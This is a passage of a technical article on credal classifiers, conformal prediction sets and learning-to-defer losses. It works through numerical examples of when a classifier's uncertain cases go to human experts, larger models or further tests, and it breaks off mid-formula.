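# Deferring indeterminate machine predictions to human experts, larger models or new data

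## What an indeterminate prediction is and what can be done with it

A classifier is a program that assigns each case a label from a fixed list, such as a diagnosis for a scan or a species for a photograph. Most modern classifiers compute a probability for every label and return the most probable one. They do this even when a case resembles nothing in their training data or two labels have nearly equal probabilities.

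Some classifiers return every label that might be the best when they cannot establish that any single one is. Researchers call this result an indeterminate prediction. The idea dates from around 2000 and has attracted new interest because neural networks often make mistakes with high confidence, which is a serious problem in medicine and other fields where errors can do great harm. Somebody still has to treat the patient or file the message, and what they should do next depends partly on why the classifier could not settle on one label.

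### From an ensemble to a credal set

The last layer of a classifying neural network turns internal scores into a distribution over the labels, which is a list of probabilities that add up to one. A single distribution can show that labels A and B are equally likely, but it cannot express doubt about the probabilities themselves. To capture that doubt, researchers train an ensemble, which is a set of networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each member of the ensemble produces its own distribution for a new case. *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual next step, averaging these distributions into one. Averaging discards the information about how much the members disagreed.

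A credal set is a set of probability distributions over the labels, all of which the model treats as possible for the case at hand. One common way to build it from an ensemble is to take the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the members' distributions. Another is to use intervals, which run from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gave each label, and include every distribution within them. The hull always lies inside the interval set, as *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) points out, and the two are identical when there are only two labels. With three or more, the interval set can include distributions that are not weighted averages of the members' distributions, so it is more conservative and may rule out fewer labels.

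The size of the set also depends on which networks we choose to count as plausible. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) keep a network if the probability it assigns to the training data is at least a fixed fraction of the probability the best network assigns. Suppose a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses. The best-fitting estimate is a 60% chance of heads, and a fair coin would produce those tosses with about 82% of the probability that estimate gives them. A threshold of 0.8 therefore admits the fair coin, but a threshold of 0.9 excludes it. If the coin is fair, the stricter threshold gives a narrower credal set that does not contain the truth.

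Löhr and colleagues also point out that the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to cluster around the best-fitting network, which makes the credal set too small. To enlarge it, they train members to different levels of fit and start each one with nearly all its probability on one label, which varies from member to member. The members therefore begin in total disagreement and converge only as far as training on the data brings them together.

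Running many networks for every case takes a lot of computation, and some newer methods need only one. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) counts how many training cases resemble the new case in the network's internal representation. The fewer similar cases there are, the larger the credal set. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model that outputs the probability intervals directly.

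### Which labels remain

One label dominates another if it has the higher probability under every distribution in the credal set. An undominated label is one that no other label beats in this way, and a credal classifier returns all of them. Suppose there are three labels and an ensemble of three members:

| | A | B | C | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | A |
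| Member 2 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.10 | B |
| Member 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | A and B tie |
| Average | 0.443 | 0.457 | 0.10 | B |

The convex hull contains infinitely many distributions, but checking the three members is enough. The gap between two labels changes linearly as one member's distribution is blended into another's, so its largest and smallest values occur at the members. *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty* (2026) gives the general version. A leads C by 0.40, 0.28 and 0.35 in the three members, so A dominates C. B also dominates C. A's lead over B is 0.10, −0.14 and zero, so neither dominates the other and the prediction is {A, B}. Member 3 doesn't affect the result, since its distribution is a blend of members 1 and 2 in the ratio 7 to 5.

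An ordinary ensemble would have returned B, on the strength of an average lead of 1.3 percentage points.

A credal set can still lead to a determinate answer. In *probly*, a software package for uncertainty in machine learning (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026), a separate decision step turns the credal set into a single label, a set of labels or an abstention. A user who needs one label can choose the one whose lowest probability in the set is highest. Here that is B, whose lowest probability is 0.40, compared with 0.38 for A.

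Which labels stay in the set also depends on the rule used. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) compares the undominated rule with a stricter one, E-admissibility, which keeps a label only if it is the most probable under at least one distribution in the credal set. Both rules give {A, B} in the example. They would differ for an ensemble whose two members give A, B and C probabilities of (0.50, 0.18, 0.32) and (0.18, 0.50, 0.32). The undominated rule would keep C, because A and B are each less probable than C under one of the members. E-admissibility would drop C, because it is not the most probable label under any blend of the two.

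### Why a determinate prediction can still be a bad one

Suppose instead that all three members had given (0.46, 0.44, 0.10). The credal set then contains a single distribution, A dominates both other labels, and the prediction is A alone. If the probabilities are right, that prediction is wrong 54% of the time. The averages in the two situations differ by less than two percentage points on any label, so someone who saw only the averages would see little difference between the split ensemble and the unanimous one.

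Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data or a better model could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even then, because the available features do not fully determine the label. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives an example. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but a dictionary would remove only the uncertainty about the word.

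The unanimous ensemble has only aleatoric uncertainty, judging by its members' predictions. The split ensemble has both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. More knowledge might establish whether A or B is more likely, but no distribution in the split ensemble's credal set gives either label a probability above 0.52. If the true distribution is in that set, even the best single label will be wrong at least 48% of the time.

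A narrow credal set is evidence only that these particular networks agree, and networks that are too similar can agree on something false. "Irreducible" uncertainty is irreducible only with the features at hand. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when plotted on one feature but separate cleanly once a second is added. Similarly, a blood test can resolve uncertainty about a diagnosis that would remain however much a model was trained on the scan.

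Distinguishing between sources of uncertainty matters when someone can refuse a case, delay it or gather more information. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the distinction may not be worth making if the system has to answer immediately, since the best guess is the same whatever the source.

### Sets from conformal prediction

A prediction set is any set of labels that a system returns in place of a single label. Credal sets are only one source of them, and a fixed list of the top three labels is also a prediction set. The most widely used alternative is conformal prediction, which uses labelled calibration cases to build prediction sets that contain the true label at a chosen average rate. It needs no ensemble and works on top of any classifier. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (Javanmardi, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard recipe in general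 form. For a target of 90% and 99 calibration cases, the recipe runs as follows.

1. Choose a score for how badly a label fits a case. A simple choice is one minus the probability that the classifier gives the label.
2. Compute the score of the true label for each of the 99 calibration cases, none of which the classifier saw in training. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest (90% of 99 plus one). Say it is 0.57.
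3. For a new case, return every label that scores 0.57 or less, which here means every label with a probability of at least 0.43.

This conformal method gives {A, B} for the averaged probabilities of the split ensemble. It also gives {A, B} for the unanimous ensemble, where the credal prediction was A alone. These sets depend on the calibration scores. If the 90th score had been 0.55, the conformal sets would have been {B} for the split ensemble and {A} for the unanimous one. If it had been 0.92, both would have contained all three labels.

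Coverage is the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true label. If the calibration cases and the future cases come from the same source, average coverage in this example will be at least 90%, and at most 91% if no scores tie. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but its prediction sets will be larger.

The guarantee holds only on average. Coverage of 97.5% on the easy four-fifths of cases and 60% on the hard fifth averages 90%, yet the hard cases are where someone most needs to rely on the set. Javanmardi and colleagues note that the simple score above can favour easy cases in this way. Adaptive prediction sets, a variant with a different score, tend to spread coverage more evenly. A patient would want conditional coverage, a 90% rate for cases exactly like hers, which the standard guarantee does not provide.

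A conformal set and a set of undominated labels can differ for the same case because they serve different purposes. Javanmardi and colleagues give an example in which A's true probability lies between 0.6 and 0.7, B's between 0.3 and 0.4, and C's between 0 and 0.1. A set that must contain the true label 90% of the time for this particular case has to be {A, B}. Only A is undominated, because its lowest probability is above the highest for B or C. Undominated labels are the candidates for the best single answer, with no guarantee of how often they include the true label. In the split example, {A, B} includes it 90% of the time because C's probability is 0.10 throughout, but in the unanimous example {A} includes it only 46% of the time.

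Several groups are trying to combine credal sets with conformal prediction. Javanmardi and colleagues build prediction sets with coverage guarantees from credal sets. Caprio et al. (2025), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, use conformal methods to construct credal sets. Chau and Zargarbashi (2026), in *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, derive credal sets from conformal output because they regard the number of labels in a set as a coarse summary of uncertainty. In their experiments, set size alone lost useful information about which cases were riskier, and the credal measures often recovered it.

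Most experiments on people who decide with prediction sets have used conformal sets, so they don't directly test whether the results hold for credal sets. The person sees a short list of labels either way, which is a reason to expect similar behaviour. But only the conformal list comes with a known rate of containing the true label, and participants may have relied on that rate.

### The naive credal classifier

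Credal classification is older than its neural versions. Marco Zaffalon presented an extension of naive Bayes to credal sets at a 1999 symposium, and Zaffalon (2001) showed how to learn it from small or incomplete samples. Moral-García, Castellano and colleagues describe this naive credal classifier as the first method for this kind of prediction. Naive Bayes combines how often each feature value occurs with each label, as if the features were independent. It needs a prior, a starting assumption that acts like a few imaginary cases added to the data. The credal version uses a whole set of priors and returns every label that is undominated across them.

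de Campos, Antonucci and Corani (2010), in *Classification with Imprecise Probability*, explain the effect with bags of marbles. Suppose the prior is worth one imaginary draw of unknown colour. After three real draws, two of them blue, the chance of blue lies anywhere from 50% to 75%. After 100 draws with 43 blue, it lies between about 42.6% and 43.6%. With little data the prior can decide the answer, and the credal classifier detects when it does.

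Dementia screening was an early application. Zaffalon, Wesnes and Petrini (2001), in *Credal Classification for Dementia Screening*, paired the classifier with a widely used battery of computerised cognitive tests and trained it on an incomplete patient database. Their journal article, *Reliable diagnoses of dementia by the naive credal classifier* (2003), reported up to 95% correct predictions and good results in distinguishing Alzheimer's disease from dementia with Lewy bodies. Such a classifier can raise its accuracy on single-label answers by leaving patients who are hard to classify undecided, so its accuracy figures need some care.

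The best evidence that the undecided cases are hard comes from Corani and Zaffalon (2008), in *Learning Reliable Classifiers From Small or Incomplete Data Sets*. They deleted 5% of the feature values at random from 18 public data sets, then compared ordinary naive Bayes with an improved credal version. Naive Bayes was right 83.2% of the time on the cases where the credal classifier returned a single label, which were about 91% of the total, and 48.4% of the time on the rest. It was less accurate on the undecided cases in every data set. On data sets with more than two labels, the credal classifier's indeterminate predictions contained the true label 84% of the time and listed an average of 2.6 labels, out of an average of 8.8 possible labels.

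Checking for low naive Bayes probabilities would often have missed these cases. Among cases where naive Bayes gave its chosen label a probability above 90%, the credal version was indeterminate on 1.5%, and naive Bayes was right on only 54% of those. de Campos and colleagues found the same pattern in 4,500 images of textures. Naive Bayes was 94% accurate on most of the images but 56% accurate on the 5% where the answer depended on the prior. In half of that 5%, it had given its chosen label a probability above 90%.

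The method can also be far too cautious. When Corani and Zaffalon applied it with worst-case assumptions about every missing value, it returned a single label for only 33% of cases, and naive Bayes correctly classified 74.2% of the cases the method left undecided. De Campos and colleagues also report that if a feature value never occurs with a label in the training data, this alone can prevent the label from dominating any other.

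It is less clear how much of the 2008 result transfers to neural networks, since naive Bayes is notoriously overconfident. Hofman and colleagues tested a range of methods on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, letting each method decline a share of the images and grading it on the rest. A single ordinary network was highly competitive. The methods that beat it included both credal ones and ones that represent uncertainty in other ways, which suggests that the quality of the ensemble matters more than the use of a credal set. The single network fell clearly behind on kinds of images absent from the training data. So if the task is only to pick out likely errors, a credal set may add little to a good network's own confidence. The stronger argument for credal sets is that they help to distinguish ignorance from noise, which matters when choosing how to respond.

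### Four responses

A system that predicts {A, B} can return that set and let the user choose. This removes C from consideration, which may be all the user needs if A and B would be treated the same way.

The model can instead ask a human expert. This is a form of deferral, which means passing a case to another decision maker, human or machine, instead of committing to a label. An expert may help with either kind of uncertainty because a doctor in the room, for example, can notice things that the model's features don't include.

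By contrast, a larger model that receives the same features can reduce only the epistemic uncertainty. It might show that B is the more likely label in the split example, but B would still be wrong in nearly half of such cases.

The remaining option is to gather data. More training cases like this one would narrow the credal set, though usually too late to help this patient. A new measurement on the patient can help immediately, and it can also reduce uncertainty that was aleatoric given the earlier measurements.

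These responses differ in cost and in what they can achieve. A system that defers only when a prediction is indeterminate would use none of them for the unanimous ensemble. It would accept the ensemble's prediction of A, which has a 54% chance of being wrong, although an expert or a further test might well have improved on it.

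## Working out which response costs least

Comparing these responses requires a common unit of loss. The simplest choice is to assign a loss of 1 to a wrong label and 0 to a correct one, so the expected loss from committing to a label is the probability that it is wrong. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the usual rule for deferral, which is to pass a case to the expert when the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. With a credal set, the model's expected loss is a range, so the comparison may not have a single answer.

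### Pricing a label and an expert

*Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) suggests calculating the cost of deferring to an expert by multiplying the expert's errors by a weight and adding a fixed fee. If a wrong label costs a hospital £2,000 and a consultation costs £200, the fee is 0.10, counting a wrong label as 1. Suppose a specialist mislabels 15% of cases like the one that split the ensemble, a generalist mislabels 42%, and both charge this fee. The expected costs under each member's distribution are as follows.

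| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit to A | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Commit to B | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Ask the specialist | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ask the generalist | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Committing to A costs between 0.50 and 0.62, and committing to B between 0.48 and 0.60. The experts' error rates come from their own records, not from the ensemble, so their costs don't vary. Deferring to the specialist costs at least 0.23 less than committing to either label under every distribution in the credal set, so the hospital can defer without working out which member is right.

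The error rate has to be the one for cases like this, because a specialist who is wrong about 5% of all patients may be wrong far more often about the patients who split the ensemble. A rough figure is sometimes enough. If the records show only that the rate is between 5% and 35%, asking the specialist costs between 0.15 and 0.45, which is still less than committing to either label. If the rate could be as high as 40%, the cost could reach 0.50, and committing to B might cost less.

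Some errors are also more serious than others. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects farms and calls out an expert when it detects signs of leaf disease. If one expert handles all the diseases of a plant, a prediction that names the wrong disease can still bring the right expert.

Unequal costs can settle an indeterminate prediction. Suppose that mistaking A for B costs 2 and every other error costs 1. Committing to B then has an expected cost between 0.86 and 1.10, while committing to A has one between 0.50 and 0.62. A has a lower expected cost than B under every distribution, although the probabilities have not changed. Deferring to the specialist would cost less than either, at most 0.40 even if all of the specialist's errors were missed cases of A.

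*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* points out that when a system takes a series of actions, deferral is most useful before the system does something irreversible, and may become less useful as side effects build up.

### When the cheapest response depends on the distribution

Suppose the specialist is away. The generalist costs 0.52, which is more than committing to A if member 1 is right and more than committing to B if member 2 is right, but less than either if member 3 is right, so the choice of whether to defer is also indeterminate.

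*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares several rules for such choices. A worst-case rule chooses the response whose highest possible cost is lowest. The highest costs are 0.62 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.52 for the generalist, so this rule defers to the generalist. A best-case rule chooses the response whose lowest possible cost is lowest. Those costs are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.52 respectively, so this rule commits to B. The best-case rule is hard to defend where errors injure people, because it chooses B based only on the member that favours B most.

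The worst-case rule also has a weakness, which Troffaes demonstrates with bets on a coin whose chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%. The rule chooses a bet that pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands, even though for every probability in that range some other bet pays more on average.

Deferral can be a safe bet of this kind. If the generalist's error rate were 48%, asking would cost 0.58, and the worst-case rule would still defer because B could cost 0.60. But under every distribution in the credal set, either A or B costs 0.55 or less, though the system can't determine which.

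Tossing a coin to choose between A and B would avoid this difficulty. A and B have a combined probability of 0.90 under all three members, so the coin toss is right 45% of the time and costs 0.55 whichever member is correct. Few hospitals would diagnose patients this way, but the calculation shows that an expert who costs more than 0.55 is a worse choice than the coin toss.

Troffaes does not name one correct rule. He considers the worst-case rule appropriate for someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution, and notes that it usually picks a single option even in complete ignorance. The advantage of keeping all the undominated options is that the list shrinks as knowledge improves, but somebody still has to choose from it.

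### Scoring a set when the follow-up is unknown

People who build classifiers often don't know who will receive the predictions or what that person will charge, but they still need to compare a classifier that returns sets of labels with one that always returns a single label. One early proposal was discounted accuracy, which gives a set of *k* labels a score of 1/*k* if it contains the true label and zero otherwise.

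Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2011), in *Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers*, justify this score with a betting game. The house pays 1 for a correct label and accepts bets only on single labels. A classifier that has narrowed the answer to *k* labels can bet on one of them at random. If the true label is among them, the classifier wins 1/*k* on average, whichever one it is. If it favoured some of the labels, it would win less on average whenever one of the others was true, so 1/*k* is the highest average win it can guarantee.

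By this measure, {A, B} is worth 0.90 × 0.50, or 0.45, the same as a coin toss between A and B. Zaffalon and colleagues think this undervalues the set. They imagine two physicians, one who always lists every possible disease and one who always names a disease at random. Both physicians get the same discounted accuracy, although only the first is open about not knowing.

Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá (2012), in *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy*, take account of the decision maker's dislike of variable results when scoring predictions. If there are two possible labels, a physician who lists both always scores 0.5, while one who guesses scores 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The averages are equal, but a risk-averse decision maker prefers the steady 0.5. This decision maker's utility is a concave function of the score, so the utility of a certain 0.5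 is greater than the average of the utilities of 0 and 1. They describe the resulting measure as part objective and part dependent on the decision maker's degree of risk aversion.

The two most common versions are u65 and u80, named after the value they give to a two-label set that contains the truth. Tran and colleagues give a general formula for a correct set of *k* labels:

score = (1/*k*) × (α + (1 − α)/*k*)

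Setting α to 1 gives discounted accuracy, 1.6 gives u65 and 2.2 gives u80.

| Size of a correct set | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 label | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 labels | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 3 labels | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The set {A, B} contains the truth 90% of the time, so it is worth 0.585 under u65 and 0.72 under u80. Under either measure, this is more than the value of returning a single label, which is at most 0.52, or all three labels. On the same scale, the specialist is worth 0.75 and the generalist 0.48.

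The argument from risk aversion is strongest for a single decision. A patient cares about one diagnosis, but an online trader who makes many trades a day cares mainly about the total. Zaffalon and colleagues calculate how much better it is, over a run of predictions, to list every label than to guess at random. With a logarithmic utility function, the advantage grows until the number of predictions equals the number of labels, then shrinks towards zero. *Credal Model Averaging for classification* (2014) illustrates the case for scores that reflect risk aversion with a hospital whose income is proportional to its doctors' discounted accuracy. But a hospital that sees thousands of patients has little reason to worry about variability in individual results.

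The value given to a two-label set can also decide which classifier scores higher. Zaffalon and colleagues consider anything from 0.6 to 0.8 reasonable and use 0.65. When there are only two labels, credal naive Bayes outscores ordinary naive Bayes if the ordinary version's accuracy on the undecided cases is below the chosen value. On a standard data set of chess endgames, that accuracy was between 59% and 65%, depending on the amount of training data. The credal classifier scored slightly higher at 0.65, but ordinary naive Bayes would have done so at 0.60. With only five training cases, the credal classifier returned a single label 2% of the time and still scored higher, at about 0.65.

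The value of {A, B} depends on what happens to it next. If A and B call for the same treatment, the set is as good as a correct label whenever it contains the truth, so it is worth 0.90. If the person who receives it can only pick one at random, it is worth 0.45. The scores u65 and u80 stand in for an unspecified follow-up, which makes them useful for comparing classifiers in advance. Once the value of a case after the actual follow-up is known, that value should replace them. For example, if a hospital sends all its undecided cases to the generalist, {A, B} should be valued at 0.48, which is what the case will be worth after the generalist has dealt with it, rather than at its u80 score of 0.72.

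Newer scores leave a similar choice to the user. The score in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Epistemic Predictions* (Manchingal, Mubashar and colleagues, 2025) adds the distance between the prediction and the truth to a penalty for imprecision, and the user decides how heavily to weight the penalty. *Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (2012) described comparing single labels with sets as an open problem when some errors are more serious than others. Tran and colleagues have since extended the family of scores that includes u65 and u80 to such cases and provided an efficient way to find the best set.

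### Indeterminacy as a trigger

Deferring only when a prediction is indeterminate, without comparing costs, misses cases where the ensemble agrees that the outcomes are almost equally likely. In the unanimous example, asking the specialist would cost 0.29 less than committing to A.

The shortcut also doesn't account for whether anyone else would do better. If the only available expert were wrong in 60% of such cases, deferral would cost 0.70, more than either A or B under any distribution in the credal set. Deferring to an excellent specialist with a fee of 0.50 would cost 0.65, which is also too much. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) adds the classifier's cost on the cases it keeps to the expert's cost on the cases it passes on. Trained deferral rules are designed to reduce that total, whereas a trigger based only on indeterminacy leaves out the expert's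 cost.

The best reason to use the shortcut is that it needs no data on the expert. A new clinic has no record of how its doctors perform on cases that are difficult for its model, and by the time it has one, some of the doctors may have left.

When a prediction is indeterminate, every label is wrong at least half the time under at least one distribution in the credal set. Of any two undominated labels, neither is more probable than the other throughout the set, so some blend of distributions makes them equally probable, and then neither can have a probability above 0.50. A dominated label is always less probable than some other label, so its probability can't be above 0.50 either. The worst-case cost of committing to a label is therefore at least half the cost of an error, and a worst-case rule would defer to anyone who costs less than that. The clinic only has to know that its doctors cost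 less than half an error, which is much easier to establish than an exact error rate.

Experiments with naive Bayes support deferring the undecided cases. Corani and Zaffalon found that the ordinary classifier's accuracy dropped considerably on these cases. Zaffalon and colleagues later ran 4,000 trials at each of several training sizes on artificial data with two labels. With 25 training cases, the credal classifier left 20% of the test cases undecided, and ordinary naive Bayes was 64% accurate on them. With 100 training cases, it left only 4% undecided, and naive Bayes was 54% accurate on those, little better than guessing. As the training data grew, the credal classifier flagged fewer cases, and a larger share of them were truly difficult.

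Indeterminacy is therefore a reasonable trigger for deferral in a system that has just gone into use, as long as consulting an expert is likely to cost less than half as much as an error. Once the records exist, it is a poor trigger. If consulting the specialist costs 0.25 times as much as an error, a hospital should defer any case in which the best label has less than a 75% chance of being right, and many of those cases will have determinate predictions.

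### Credal models that decide when to commit

Several recent credal models include a rule for committing or abstaining. *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) describes two image classifiers that abstain when their total uncertainty is above a threshold. They then flag the excess as epistemic or aleatoric, which helps the user choose between a larger model and a new measurement. Below the threshold, they return a set of labels designed to contain the true one with high probability. Caprio and colleagues report better accuracy and calibration on standard image collections and a marked improvement in detecting unfamiliar images. The user still has to set the threshold, and could sensibly base it on the cost of the follow-up.

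How often a credal model gives a single answer also depends on how its designers build the ensemble. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* trains some members on all the examples and others only on the harder ones, so that their predictions differ on cases that might look different in use. This ensemble outperformed earlier credal methods at selecting which medical cases to answer. Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke (2025), in *Credal Ensembling in Multi-Class Classification*, tested a method that can discard outlying members, so that a single unusual network doesn't make a prediction indeterminate.

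The most detailed measurements come from language models. For *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters (small sets of extra weights) for each of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The system commits to an answer if the lowest probability any adapter gives it is above the highest probability any adapter gives to any other answer. Otherwise it returns every answer that remains possible.

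On two multiple-choice science tests, the system committed to an answer on 73% to 91% of the questions and got about 90% to 98% of those right. Most of the benefit came from having an ensemble. Manchingal and colleagues also averaged the same adapters and answered the same share of questions. The credal rule's accuracy ranged from 0.2 percentage points below that of averaging to 1.7 points above it.

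The rule made more difference when the evidence was bad. In a test with open-ended questions about a passage, the system committed to an answer on 31% to 48% of questions and was right on 91% to 96% of those. Giving its best answer to every question would have made it right on only 74% to 78%. When Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passages with wrong ones, it committed on only 4% to 8% of questions. Only 22% to 33% of those answers were right, so abstaining more often did not make the remaining answers trustworthy.

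They also tested a version with an explicit penalty, in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one loses κ and abstaining scores 0. If *p* is the answer's lowest probability in the credal set, answering scores at least *p* − κ(1 − *p*) on average. The worst-case rule is therefore to answer when *p* is at least κ/(1 + κ). On the scale used for the specialist, where an error has a loss of 1, this is equivalent to a loss of 1/(1 + κ) for abstaining.

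On the passage questions, one model answered 54% of questions with 93% accuracy when κ was 0.5, and 16% with no errors when κ was 4. The original rule has no cost parameter, but it agreed with the κ = 1 rule on all but 9 of 2,250 prompts, so in practice it treated abstaining as costing half as much as an error. That is too high for a hospital where consulting the specialist costs 0.25 as much as an error. The hospital should set κ to 3 and commit only when *p* is at least 0.75.

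The rule has no threshold to tune, but its results still depend on arbitrary choices such as the number of adapters. Adding an adapter can widen the range of probabilities but never narrow it. When Manchingal and colleagues applied the rule to the first word of the answer, one model committed on 39% of questions with two adapters and 27% with five. Differences in style between adapters can also look like disagreement. On trivia questions that came with a passage, the system's best answer was right on 76% to 86% of questions, but the system committed on only 1% to 6%, largely because the adapters formatted their answers differently.

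The method is also slow. Producing candidate answers to the passage questions took 7 to 12 seconds each, and checking which ones meant the same thing took another 5 to 12. A common single-model method of measuring uncertainty took 2 to 3 seconds. Since all five adapters share one underlying model, they can also all repeat its mistakes, and the system then gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

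## Training a system to defer to a human expert

A hospital rarely knows in advance how often its specialist would be right about a particular kind of case, but it may have the specialist's diagnoses of old cases. Learning to defer uses such records to train a deferral rule, which predicts which new cases the specialist would handle better than the classifier. The rule and the classifier are often trained together. The simplest version has a single expert.

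### The deferral loss and its best rule

The classifier assigns a label to each case, and the deferral rule determines whether the system uses that label or passes the case to a human expert. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, by Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag, scores the two together with a deferral loss. The loss is 1 if the system keeps a case and the classifier is wrong, or if it defers and the expert is wrong. Otherwise the loss is 0.

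The best rule follows from looking at one case at a time. If the system keeps the case, it should choose the most probable label, and its expected loss is one minus that label's probability. If it defers, its expected loss is one minus the probability that the expert is right about cases with these features. The decision on one case has no effect on the others, so the total loss is lowest when the system takes the smaller of the two every time:

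defer when P(expert is right) ≥ P(most probable label)

A consultation fee comes off the left-hand side, so the specialist, who is right 85% of the time and charges 0.10, counts as 0.75.

The rule only requires the system to estimate how often the expert is right about patients with scans similar to this patient's, so the system doesn't need the expert's knowledge.

If the expert is equally accurate on every case, the left-hand side is constant and the rule becomes a confidence threshold, such as the 75% threshold for the specialist. C. K. Chow worked out this threshold rule decades ago for classifiers that can decline to answer. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (Cao, Mozannar and colleagues, 2023) describes the deferral rule as a generalisation of Chow's rule.

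A threshold is no longer enough when the expert's accuracy varies. Suppose a classifier is 80% sure about each of two X-rays, and the radiologist is correct on 95% of images like the first but only 70% of images like the second. Ignoring fees, the system should defer the first and keep the second, but a threshold would treat them the same way.

### Adding a "defer" output

Neural networks learn through many small adjustments to their weights, each in the direction that reduces the loss. The deferral loss counts errors, so a small adjustment usually leaves it unchanged and occasionally makes it jump, which leaves no slope to follow. Cao and colleagues note that minimising it is NP-hard even in simple settings, so no known method solves every instance efficiently. Researchers therefore train on a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute whose minimum leads to the same decisions.

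Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more label. A classifier with three labels gets a fourth output, "defer", and a softmax function turns the four scores into positive numbers *q* that add up to one. The loss for a training case is

−log *q*(true label) − [expert was right] × log *q*(defer)

where the bracket equals 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. The first term rewards the network for putting weight on the true label. The second rewards it for putting weight on "defer", but only in cases the expert got right. Once trained, the system takes whichever output is largest.

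To find the minimum, consider all the cases with the same features. Let η₁, η₂ and η₃ be the probabilities of the labels and *p* the probability that the expert is right. The average loss is

−η₁ log *q*₁ − η₂ log *q*₂ − η₃ log *q*₃ − *p* log *q*(defer)

The four weights add up to 1 + *p*. Since the four *q*s must add up to one, the loss is lowest when each *q* is proportional to its weight, which makes the best outputs η/(1 + *p*) for each label and *p*/(1 + *p*) for "defer". These all have the same denominator, so "defer" is the largest exactly when *p* is at least as high as every label's probability, which is the best rule for when to defer.

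For the unanimous ensemble and a specialist who is right 85% of the time, the best outputs are about 0.25 for A, 0.24 for B, 0.05 for C and 0.46 for "defer", so the system defers.

A surrogate with this property is Bayes-consistent. This guarantee assumes that training can reach any function, but no real network can represent every function. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) also seek a guarantee that accounts for the chosen family of networks. Under this guarantee, if some member of the family would make no errors together with its expert, minimising the surrogate must lead to a system that makes none. Neither guarantee implies the other, and the 2020 surrogate has only the first. Later surrogates have both, including one from 2023 whose Bayes-consistency was at first an open question, according to *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026). Both guarantees are minimum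 requirements for a loss, and neither shows how well a system trained on a few thousand hospital records will perform.

### Estimating how accurate the expert is

A hospital may also want to know *p* itself, for instance because the specialist's fee has changed. The formulas above give *p* = *q*(defer) / (1 − *q*(defer)). In the example, this is 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, which is the correct value.

This ratio has no upper limit. It reaches 1 when *q*(defer) is 0.5 and 1.5 when *q*(defer) is 0.6, although an expert's accuracy can't exceed 1. A perfectly trained network would never put more than 0.5 on "defer", but real networks are often overconfident, and Cao and colleagues report that these impossible values occur frequently. The ratio also magnifies smaller errors. If *q*(defer) is 0.49 when it should be 0.46, the estimate of the expert's accuracy rises from 0.85 to 0.96. Capping the estimate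 at 1 doesn't help much, because the system would then treat the expert as infallible.

Cao and colleagues trace the problem to the symmetry of the loss, which treats "defer" like any other label. Only one label can be true, so the label probabilities must sum to one, but the expert's accuracy is not part of that sum. For example, an expert can be 95% accurate on a case where label A has a probability of 95%. Cao and colleagues prove that surrogates built in this way from a symmetric loss always lead to an unbounded estimate of the expert's accuracy, whether or not they use softmax.

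Verma and Nalisnick (2022) proposed one repair, a one-versus-all loss. It replaces the softmax with separate yes-or-no questions: is the label A, is it B, is it C, and will the expert be right? Each answer is a probability, but the label probabilities need not add up to one. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, point out that several can exceed 0.5 at once, which makes the highest one hard to compare with the expert's accuracy.

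Cao and colleagues' own repair is an asymmetric softmax. The labels share a softmax among themselves, so their probabilities add up to one. The expert's accuracy has a formula of its own:

*p* = exp(defer score) / [exp(defer score) + sum of exp(score) over all labels except the top one]

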